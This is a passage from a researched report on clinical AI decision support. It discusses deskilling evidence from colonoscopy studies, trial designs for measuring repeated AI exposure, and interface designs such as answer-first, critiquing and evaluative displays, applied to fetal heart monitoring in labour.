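In cases like these, the argument that doctors should overrule the AI because they diagnose better is now very weak, and the philosophical case for deferring to a more accurate source is stronger. Doctors need another reason to judge independently, such as having information the AI lacks or being able to recognise the particular cases it gets wrong. Getting the six cases in the example right is worthwhile only if doctors can do it without getting many more wrong.

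The results may not hold in a hospital. The physicians worked alone, whereas hospital doctors often refer a puzzling patient to a specialist or discuss the case with a team. The cases were also unusual, which is why journals published them. Most importantly, a simulated case contains only findings that were noticed and written down, so it does not test whether a doctor would see that a patient is more breathless than an hour ago or suspect that the patient is hiding how much they drink. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the patients independently.

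The success of one kind of AI at diagnosing rare diseases from written cases gives a midwife no reason to defer to software that reads fetal heart traces (CTGs). That software is a different kind of AI, and in Many and Many's review it was only modestly better than guessing.

### Applying the measures to labour

An experiment on CTG could follow the standard design closely. Midwives and obstetricians would read stored traces from labours with known outcomes, record a plan, see a risk score that was sometimes deliberately wrong, and record a final plan. The experiment should give them the clinical facts as well as the trace, because staff on a ward would use both.

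Asking clinicians to read a stored trace once would still leave out much of the work. Labour lasts for hours, and a midwife may see the score change dozens of times while also caring for the woman. Ultrasound scanning is similarly hard to test because the person holding the probe decides what to look at next. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no comparable experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions while they were scanning. Evidence from still images may not apply to either task.

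The two measures have a further problem because harm is rare. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 labours, 100 babies were dangerously short of oxygen, and the software and the clinician made independent errors. Suppose the clinician now always drops any concern when the software gives no alarm, and always ignores the alarm when the software alone gives one.

The clinician starts out wrong and the software right in 1,806 labours. In 1,782 of these, the clinician raises a false alarm and the software correctly indicates that the baby is well. In the other 24, the software detects a baby in danger whom the clinician missed. The habit corrects all the false alarms and none of the missed babies, so the correction rate is almost 99%. The clinician also rightly ignores 792 false alarms from the software and wrongly abandons 14 true concerns, so the resistance rate is 98%.

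Both scores look nearly perfect even though the clinician now finds 56 of the 100 babies in danger, compared with 70 without the software. The number falls because the clinician acts only when they and the software have both raised an alarm. An experiment on CTG would need to report the correction and resistance rates separately for babies in danger and for healthy babies, and include enough babies in danger to estimate their rates.

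## What long use does to skill

Experiments that give people right and wrong advice usually last a single session, but a midwife might use the same software for years. The midwife's own ability to read a trace could change over that time. The ward depends on that ability when the software fails or when someone has to notice that a risk score is wrong.

### Three effects and how to tell them apart

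Deskilling is losing an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over part of the work. A trainee who has always worked with the machine may never acquire the ability, which researchers call never-skilling. A clinician can also keep the ability but stop applying it, for example by glancing at a trace instead of studying it because the software usually catches problems. All three worsen a clinician's performance without the machine, but they would look different in the data.

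| Effect | Work without AI while the AI is in use elsewhere | After the hospital removes the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skill lost | Gets worse over months or years | Stays worse until the clinician has practised again |
| Skill never acquired | Trainees level off below those who learned without AI | Stays poor until someone teaches them |
| Skill kept but not applied | Gets worse soon after the AI arrives | Recovers quickly, and may look normal in a test |

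*AI as Teammate* (2026) points out that deskilling is relatively easy to detect, because a clinician's results can be compared with earlier ones. Trainees have no earlier results, so researchers need to compare them with a similar group who trained without AI. Trainees' results with AI don't show whether they have learned anything, since those results can look good either way. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warned that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the trainee had to work without it.

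Experienced staff can also fail to acquire skills. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that a clinician with long general experience may know little about a particular condition. A midwife who has read thousands of traces may have seen very few with a sinusoidal pattern, and might never learn to recognise the pattern if software always identified it first. The same article describes "mis-skilling", or learning something false from the AI's mistakes.

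### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of a decline in skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of their examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with preventing more cancer.

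Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to allow for staff getting used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

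| | Before AI | After AI arrived, AI off | After AI arrived, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to decision support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI.

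Under this explanation, endoscopists keep their skill but do not apply it, despite the word "deskilling" in the title. They are unlikely to have lost skill through lack of practice, because they still did 648 examinations without AI in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. To rule out an ordinary change over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would not change much in a few months. That argument counts equally against a loss of skill caused by AI.

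The decline may have had nothing to do with AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier endoscopists may have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so the researchers could not fully adjust for this.

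The results with AI give some support to these explanations. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Yet detection with AI in the second period was lower than detection without it in the first, although chance could explain the difference. Patients with fewer adenomas, or endoscopists in a hurry, would reduce detection both with and without AI, but so might endoscopists becoming less attentive.

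The decline also varied between endoscopists and between centres. Adenoma detection fell by 15 percentage points among the five women and by 3 among the 14 men, and chance could explain the men's decline. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about two thirds of them examined by the women. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, but that rate may have been partly luck, in which case it would have fallen anyway.

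*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a further objection, that the study's secondary measures did not decline significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, as much as the detection rate did, though the estimate for the average was less precise. The number of advanced adenomas did not fall, but these were so rare that the study could have missed a drop of almost half.

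Endoscopists may also have shifted their attention. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that someone who expects AI to spot growths might concentrate on getting the whole bowel lining into view. They call this skill reallocation. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe the study as "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real.

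If using AI on some patients makes endoscopists less careful with others, the randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI. Endoscopists in those trials often worked both with and without it, so part of the apparent benefit would have come from worse care in the comparison group.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence about skill after exposure to AI only in the Polish study. At least two other colonoscopy studies are relevant, and neither found a decline.

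In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. A polyp is a growth on the bowel lining that may or may not be an adenoma.

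| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they were using it. Once the endoscopists stopped, neither group's performance differed significantly from its baseline. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the Polish ones because of when each study measured performance. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If the decline disappears when endoscopists stop using AI, that would be consistent with their having kept the skill but not applied it.

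The Norwegian study cannot establish this, because it did not measure work without AI during the middle phase. It may also have missed a lasting loss. The confidence interval for the experienced group is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The inexperienced group had over a year of further practice between the first and last phases, which could have made up for any harm from AI. Three of the seven did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase. Yuichi Mori co-authored both studies, so the Norwegian one is not a fully independent check.

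The experienced Norwegians may also have made little use of the AI. For *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026), Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used similar tools. Early-career endoscopists often responded to every alert, while mid-career ones tended to inspect the bowel themselves and consult the AI selectively. Most late-career endoscopists stopped using it because its false alarms distracted them. People who switch off the AI cannot become dependent on it, so including them in an average can hide an effect on everyone else.

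*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. Endoscopists who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved in those rooms, while the others did not change significantly. The better endoscopists may have learned from the AI, but they might have improved anyway with three more years of practice. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the findings, acknowledges that the study team included developers of the AI.

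A critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that Okumura and colleagues found larger adenomas more often in examinations without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. Differences between the patients could also explain this, though the researchers matched the two groups. Either way, the detection rate is an imperfect measure of skill, because an endoscopist who finds many tiny adenomas can have a high rate and still miss the growths that matter most.

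### Trainees who learned with AI

Some trainees seem to have done better after learning with AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI to three who had trained without it. Each then did 1,000 examinations without AI. The AI-trained endoscopists found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to miss (12.5% against 7.1%).

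Orzeszko and colleagues think that the trainees learned from frequent alerts to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. The AI-trained group did spend about a minute longer inspecting it, though inspection times were missing for 38% of examinations. An alert during training could work like a teacher pointing at the screen, if the trainee looks at the spot and learns what was there.

But the study had 6,000 patients and only six endoscopists, and nobody assigned them to a type of training at random. Trainees' detection rates vary a lot, from 14% to 36% in earlier research that Orzeszko and colleagues cite. If trainees' true rates had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, two groups of three would differ by at least 5 points about one time in five, even if the type of training made no difference.

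A small randomised trial of software used only for teaching had a similar result. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, 12 trainee radiologists learned to classify breast ultrasound images by studying alone, with computer-aided diagnosis or with an expert. Their average scores afterwards were 38, 52 and 54 respectively. With about four people in each group, the trial shows only that software can teach, not that trainees learn from using it in routine work.

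Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. Participants given AI did better while they had it, but afterwards they did worse and gave up more often than those who had not used it. They probably made less effort, since they are unlikely to have forgotten any mathematics during an experiment. Making less effort would slow learning if it became a habit.

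The effect on trainees may therefore depend on whether they still try each problem themselves. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) examines this with logic puzzles, recording how often people ask for AI help and how long they work on their own. A study of trainee midwives could similarly record whether they classify a trace before looking at the risk score.

*Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026) suggests that hospitals might restrict AI access for trainees who don't yet have basic competence. This would protect trainees who would otherwise copy the AI's answers, but deprive others of a useful way to learn. The evidence is too weak to show which group is larger.

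### What experienced staff notice in themselves

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), staff who plan radiotherapy for cancer reported getting worse at planning treatment by hand and at checking the quality of plans. In a discussion of these risks, one participant objected that AI had made them 15% faster, and another asked what would happen when it failed "and we've forgotten how to think". Participants then recalled near-misses that they had not previously connected with a loss of skill.

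These accounts cannot show how much skill anyone lost, because nobody tested the staff before and after. People may also blame AI for mistakes they would have made anyway. One physicist said they always checked the AI but sometimes doubted their own judgement when they disagreed with it. A test of planning without AI might not detect this physicist's difficulty, which is acting on what they know when the AI disagrees.

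### Why a single session cannot settle the matter

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that researchers should estimate separately. In an invented example, midwives read 100 traces in the sixth month of a trial, and their results depend on their earlier use of the software.

| Use of the software | Traces read correctly in month six |
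|---|---|
| Never had it | 70 |
| Gets it for the first time in month six | 80 |
| Has had it since the start | 76 |
| Had it for five months, then lost it | 65 |

Midwives who have just received the software make 10 more correct readings than those who have never had it, and this difference is the immediate effect. The habituation effect is the change from repeated use among midwives who have the software now, here 4 fewer correct readings (76 against 80). Adding the two gives the global effect of 6 more, which is what a hospital gains by using the software all the time instead of never. The skilling effect is the difference between midwives who have just lost the software and those who never had it, and it is 5 fewer correct readings. A positive skilling effect would mean that midwives had learned from using the software.

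In this example, the software still helps after six months, but the midwives perform worse without it than they did before they started using it. An experiment that ends after one session would measure roughly the immediate benefit of 10 and miss the habituation and skilling effects, which depend on earlier use.

A longer trial can also miss effects on skill. Many trials randomize whether the clinician sees the AI's advice for each patient. A clinician working without the advice may have seen it for earlier patients, so the comparison group is not free of its influence. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can bias the results even if clinicians lose no skill.

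For instance, suppose an algorithm is right 80% of the time and constant use gradually makes clinicians 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. In a trial that shows them its advice on half of their patients, agreement rises by only 10 points in the long run. If clinicians agree as readily with wrong advice as with right advice, each extra point of agreement makes them 0.6 points more accurate, because they gain 0.8 points from right advice and lose 0.2 from wrong advice. The trial therefore underestimates the benefit of constant use by 6 percentage points.

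Researchers can avoid this bias and estimate the global effect by assigning each clinician to have the AI either always or never. To estimate the other effects as well, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial, in which some clinicians always have the AI, some never do, some gain it at different times, and some lose it at different times. At any point, researchers can estimate the skilling effect by comparing clinicians who have just lost the AI with those who have not yet had it.

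The Polish and Norwegian studies each lack part of this design. The Polish endoscopists switched between working with and without AI, and none worked without it throughout. The Norwegians all lost the AI, but the study had no comparison group that had never used it, so we can't tell how they would have changed anyway.

Even the skilling effect does not distinguish a lost skill from one that clinicians have stopped applying, because it measures performance just after the AI is removed. To tell which has happened, researchers would have to keep testing the same clinicians. Those whose results recovered within days had probably been inattentive, while those whose results stayed poor until they practised again had probably lost some skill.

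Such trials need many clinicians. Wang and Baiocchi simulated growing automation bias and found that, when habituation was strong, their design needed at least about 175 clinicians to estimate the global effect better than randomising each decision did. When habituation was weak, it needed about 3,700. On a labour ward, midwives also see each other's screens and discuss traces, so researchers might have to randomise whole hospitals. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with repeated exposure at all.

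### Reading traces and listening to the heartbeat

No published study appears to have measured the effect of long-term use of CTG software on people's ability to read traces without it. Da Silva, Cordioli and colleagues argue in *When technology advances faster than competence* (2026) that obstetrics is especially at risk of deskilling. They describe a trainee who waits for the risk score before forming a judgement, because the system has usually worked well enough. Their argument is plausible, but they report no measurements of skill and call for long-term studies.

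The INFANT trial could not have detected deskilling, although it recruited for more than three years. The same staff looked after both groups, so any loss of skill could have harmed babies in both.

A study could test midwives and obstetricians before their hospital adopts the software and every few months afterwards. They would read stored traces from labours with known outcomes, without seeing a risk score. Testing staff at hospitals that have not yet adopted the software would show how much people improve or decline without it. The study should include trainees who have never worked without the software. Researchers should also observe ordinary shifts when the software is unavailable, because someone who reads traces carefully in a test may not do so during a night shift.

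CTG itself may have weakened an older skill, listening to the baby's heartbeat at intervals. *Intelligent Structured Intermittent Auscultation (ISIA)* described this skill as rapidly disappearing from midwifery because staff preferred CTG. A nurse on the American ward that De Vries and colleagues observed said people had come to rely on the monitor instead of their hands, and that hands-on assessment was hard to teach "because technology is everywhere".

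British research suggests that midwives get little practice in listening to the fetal heartbeat. In the study by MacLellan and colleagues, a midwife qualified for six years said that training once a year was not enough, because they would have forgotten some of it by the following month. *Intermittent auscultation fetal monitoring practice in different UK birth settings* cites a study of 303 midwifery students who knew the method well, though some lacked confidence in doing it. Neither finding shows how accurately midwives or students listen. To test that, researchers could play them recordings of heartbeats with known rates and decelerations, and compare midwives who listen often with those who mostly use CTG.

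### Whether some skills can be given up

Losing a skill is not always a problem. Few people can still work out a square root by hand, but this does no harm because calculators do it better. Van de Sande and colleagues argue similarly that clinicians can hand over parts of their work to AI where good evidence shows that it improves results or saves time, and then focus on other parts. A midwife who no longer had to measure decelerations could spend more time with the woman.

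Their conditions for this are that staff can still work when the AI is missing or faulty, and can recognise when it is misleading them. To check, hospitals should measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of practice without it.

Occasional failures alone would not give staff enough practice. If a midwife cares for 50 women in labour a year and the software is unavailable 1% of the time, the midwife will have to manage without it about once every two years. A hospital could prepare for this by keeping a few experts on call, but they would have to be available at night and arrive within minutes.

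Recognising a misleading output is harder, because it may require the skill the software has replaced. Someone who cannot calculate a square root can still check a calculator's answer by multiplying it by itself, but there is no similar check for a risk score. A midwife can notice a lost signal or find that the monitor has recorded the mother's pulse, but someone usually has to read the trace to see that a low score is wrong for a particular baby. Experts who review past cases could discover that the software often misses a certain pattern, but probably too late to help the baby whose trace first showed it.

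The software also has to be good enough to justify the loss of skill. Calculators are almost never wrong, but randomised trials have not yet shown that software used in labour benefits babies.

Hospitals may also struggle to recover a skill if they later decide they want it back. De Vries and colleagues give the example of breech babies, who are positioned to be born bottom or feet first. After a large study found that caesareans were safer for them, vaginal breech births almost disappeared. Other researchers have since challenged that study, but few clinicians now have the experience to manage such a birth or to teach others how.

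## Designs meant to keep clinicians reasoning

Most decision-support tools give clinicians an answer to accept or reject. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) calls "decision support" a misnomer for such tools, because ready-made conclusions compete with clinicians' own judgement. Designers have tried changing when the advice appears and what the clinician has to do before seeing it, and some have removed the recommendation altogether.

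An invented example makes the differences easier to see. A baby's baseline heart rate has risen gradually over four hours, from 125 beats a minute when labour began to 150. Variability is normal and there are no late decelerations, but thick meconium has just appeared in the waters. A midwife who started work an hour ago sees that 150 is within the normal range, classifies the trace as normal and plans to review it again in an hour.

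The midwife has missed the rise that makes the trace suspicious under NICE's rules. With meconium as an added risk factor, the midwife should ask an obstetrician or senior midwife for an urgent review.

### Recording a judgement first

In the simplest design, clinicians record their own judgement before they see the software's estimate. For example, a midwife reading a fetal heart trace might enter "normal, review in an hour" and then see that the software estimates a high risk. The midwife can keep the first answer or change it. The aim is to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stick to an initial impression and give too little weight to later evidence. A midwife who saw "high risk" first might interpret the trace to match. Recording the judgement first also keeps it independent of the software's estimate, so agreement between the two is stronger evidence.

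*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output with each image. The other eight had to record their own answers before they could see the AI's output.

| | AI shown with the image | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
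| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output were less likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. They changed only about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. If these figures are typical, showing the AI's output immediately raises accuracy by 2 percentage points when the AI is right and lowers it by 4 when the AI is wrong, so it is better on average if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. This AI was right 94% of the time overall, and the two groups were almost equally accurate (91% and 90%). With so few radiologists, all these differences are uncertain.

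Answering first did not take longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but the radiologists who answered first gave the AI much lower ratings for speeding up their work.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 doctors work through written cases with a version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82% after seeing it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the analysis first scored about 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1 to 16). Among doctors who followed the instructions, answering first took about a minute and a half longer per case.

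The doctors who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis. Some of their improvement could have come from looking at the case again. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so the effect of a second look can't be separated from the effect of the AI.

Having doctors answer first also made the AI less independent. Doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the AI's list of diagnoses then tended to match theirs, even though the designers had told the model to disregard them. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group and found that the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had gone first, but in only 3% when the AI had. According to *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), such influence can make the advice better or worse. In both cases,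 a doctor may mistake the AI's agreement for independent confirmation. Designers can avoid this by having the AI produce its answer before it receives the doctor's. CTG software that reads only the trace does not have this problem.

Another comparison, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), found no clear advantage in having doctors answer before they saw the AI's suggestions. Doctors who answered first corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors after seeing the suggestions, but a group that worked with the AI from the start did about as well, and sometimes better.

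Overall, this design helps people keep their right answers but also their wrong ones. In the invented labour, the midwife would see a high score that contradicts what they have just written, and might look again and notice the rise in the baseline. But the score alone does not direct them to the baseline, and a midwife who has dismissed many false alarms could easily dismiss this one.

### Delays and required checks

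Recording an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, which deliberately interrupts a quick judgement to make the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. Early examples include checklists, pauses before settling on a diagnosis, and requiring doctors to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

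Buçinca and colleagues (2021) brought cognitive forcing to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed pictures of meals to 199 people recruited online and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. These three cognitive forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

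| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | (no advice) | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but participants still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI.

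Cognitive forcing barely changed accuracy over all the questions, so it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The figures imply that people chose the right ingredient on about 72% of those questions with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. That loss of 5 points on three quarters of the questions almost cancels out the gain of 19 points on the rest, where the AI was wrong. If the effects were the same with an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about 4 points. This is a rough estimate, since the loss could be due to chance and people might treat a better AI differently.

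When the advice was wrong, participants did best with the systems they liked and trusted least. Mainly people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited, so cognitive forcing may be least effective for the people who most need prompting to think. The participants were laypeople choosing ingredients, and clinicians, who have more knowledge and more at stake, might respond differently.

Independent analysis and late presentation of the AI's findings also use up time that AI is supposed to save, as *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (2025) points out. A hospital that buys software to read scans faster may turn off a feature that slows reading down.

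A required check is easier to justify if it produces useful information. On the labour ward, software could ask for the mother's temperature and the baseline at the start of labour before showing a risk score. The midwife in the example would have to look up the earlier baseline and would probably notice the rise, even if the score was wrong or never appeared. A 30-second wait would not give her this information if she spent it adjusting the sensor.

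### Commenting only on the clinician's plan

With a critiquing system, the clinician proposes a plan first, and the program comments on it instead of producing its own. Perry Miller built an early one, ATTENDING, in the early 1980s. An anaesthetist described a patient and proposed how to give the anaesthetic, and the program wrote a commentary on the risks of that plan and the alternatives.

In the hypothetical labour, the midwife would enter "normal, review in an hour" and the software would display a comment such as "Baseline has risen by 25 since labour began. Thick meconium recorded. Guideline advises urgent review." It would not show a risk score. If the midwife had already called the obstetrician, it would display nothing.

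The comment has two advantages over a score shown after the midwife's answer. It identifies what the midwife missed, and the midwife can check it in seconds by scrolling back through the trace. It also appears only when there is something to discuss, so staff who plan well are rarely interrupted.

Guerlain and colleagues (*Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*, 1999) tested critiquing with laboratory staff who were identifying antibodies in blood samples. Staff made fewer errors when the software commented on their work than when the comments were switched off, even on a case the software was not fully equipped to handle. The result is encouraging, but antibody tests have definite answers and well-understood rules. Experts often disagree about CTG traces, so critiquing software could enforce one school of opinion.

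The GPT-4 system in the trial by Everett and colleagues included critiques too. After the doctor and the AI each analysed a case, it could display a table of all the diagnoses, showing who proposed each one and the evidence for and against it. Among doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The trial did not separate the effect of the critiques from that of the AI's own diagnoses, which the doctors also saw. In 10% of these cases the system failed to display the table.

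Critiquing requires somebody to enter the plan in a form the software can use, and on a busy ward the midwife may do this late or not at all. Clinicians can also ignore the software's comments, as they often did with the red alerts from Penda Health's tool in Nairobi.

A less obvious danger is that clinicians can mistake silence for approval. Suppose the sensor has been picking up the mother's pulse and neither the midwife nor the software has detected the error. The plan looks reasonable for the recorded trace, so the software makes no comment. A midwife who has learned to expect comments on mistakes may take this as confirmation that all is well.

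### Evidence for and against each option

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed "evaluative AI", in which software gives evidence for and against the options a person is considering and does not recommend any of them. Miller set out the idea in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The clinician can start with their own hypothesis and then look at others. For the invented labour, the screen might show this:

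| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on and review in an hour | Normal variability, no late decelerations | Baseline up by 25, new thick meconium |
| Ask for urgent review and look for a cause | Baseline up by 25, new thick meconium, temperature not taken for four hours | Normal variability, no late decelerations |
| Deliver now by caesarean | Baseline up by 25, birth may be hours away | Normal variability, no late decelerations, risks of surgery |

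The critiquing system commented only on the midwife's plan, but this table would appear even if the plan was good. It also shows why someone might reasonably disagree. An obstetrician who wants to operate can see two reassuring features that count against doing so.

The midwife still has to weigh the evidence, which takes time and skill. A table with two items on each side can make a weak case look as strong as a good one. The software can also steer people without making a recommendation, because a designer has to decide which options and facts to include.

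Thao Le, Tim Miller and colleagues tested a version of this approach in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). People who saw evidence for and against each answer made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who saw a recommendation. They were also slightly more likely to reject the AI when it was right. The experiments did not involve clinicians treating patients.

### Which pieces of information change a doctor's plan

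Instead of testing whole designs, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied the separate pieces of information that AI can give. They call these reasoning cues and examined eight:

- features that a patient shares with similar patients;
- features that are unusual for such patients;
- the risk of a bad outcome;
- whether that risk differs between treatments;
- how often other doctors chose a given treatment;
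- whether most of those doctors chose the same one;
- the mere mention of a treatment;
- a recommended treatment.

Software produced the cues by searching the records of an American hospital for the 100 patients most similar to the current one. Twenty-five doctors training in intensive care thought aloud while planning treatment for four patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Each doctor had AI for three of the patients, with a different display each time, and no AI for the fourth.

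Just mentioning a treatment sometimes changed the doctors' plans. In one case, the patient had probably accumulated too much fluid. Of the 19 doctors whose display mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid, 12 considered starting them and nine started them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered it. The doctor who treated the real patient had not given diuretics, and nobody knows which choice was better.

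Unusual patient features made doctors look more closely. One display highlighted a patient's history of heart-valve disease, although her latest scan showed none. Four of the five doctors who saw this searched for other signs of heart trouble and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. Features typical of similar patients had no visible effect on anyone's reasoning.

Other doctors' choices were also persuasive. One participant was about to stop fluids and give diuretics, then saw that "pretty much nobody did that" and looked for another approach. Seeing others' choices could prevent an eccentric decision, but it could also discourage a good one. If mistakes are widespread in the records, showing clinicians those choices passes the mistakes on, just as software trained on clinicians' readings can repeat their errors.

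Differences in risk between treatments are even easier to misread. Suppose the display shows that similar patients survived more often after diuretics. Doctors may have given diuretics mainly to patients who were already recovering, in which case the drug did not cause the difference. The same problem arose in the pneumonia records, where patients with asthma seemed to be at low risk. Participants preferred such figures to broad recommendations and called them "true data", so they may not have been suspicious enough of them.

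Sivaraman and colleagues showed how doctors use information in their reasoning, which is useful for choosing what to test next, but they did not measure whether any cue made decisions more accurate. Their participants wanted help mainly with decisions that guidelines leave open, and only confirmation for routine ones. Clinicians on a labour ward might therefore want a prompt about what is unusual in an ambiguous trace, but find it annoying when the trace is obviously pathological.

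### Stating uncertainty or withholding advice

Software can also show how uncertain its estimates are, so that clinicians know when to rely on it less. A risk of 12% is well calibrated if about 12 in every 100 babies with that score turn out to be in danger. But a midwife cannot tell from a calibrated score whether the software was trained on many traces like this one or whether half the signal was missing, so the display needs to show both separately.

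Turning a score into a flag hides uncertainty. In *Who Goes First?*, the AI showed radiologists its exact confidence in each finding and flagged the finding once that confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of findings just below this line and 48% of those just above it, although the AI's confidence was nearly the same. Those who gave their own answer first reported 25% and 40%. A traffic light on a CTG monitor could similarly lead clinicians to judge two babies differently when their scores are almost equal.

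Showing a confidence percentage may not help much by itself. In the food experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between participants who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain and those who saw only the explanation. To use a confidence figure well, people need some idea of how their own chance of being right compares with it.

Withholding advice avoids this problem by leaving the hardest cases to the clinician. In an invented example, software reads 100 traces. It gets 78 of the 80 clear ones right but only 12 of the 20 with a poor signal, for a total of 90. A midwife working alone would get 14 of those 20 right. If the software withholds its advice on those 20 and the midwife follows it on the rest, together they get 92 right.

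The gain from withholding the score when the signal is poor is small, and it depends on the midwife reading those traces better than the software does. It also disappears if staff treat a missing score as reassuring, so a screen that shows "signal too poor to assess" in place of the score is safer than one that shows no alarm.

Clinicians may also want advice most when the software has the least evidence to give them. In the sepsis study, the display gave no result for a treatment if fewer than 10 of the 100 similar patients had received it. One doctor thought this tool could have been the most useful, but complained that "it just never really provided an answer". Developers will be tempted to respond to such complaints by showing weaker evidence.

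### When explanations help

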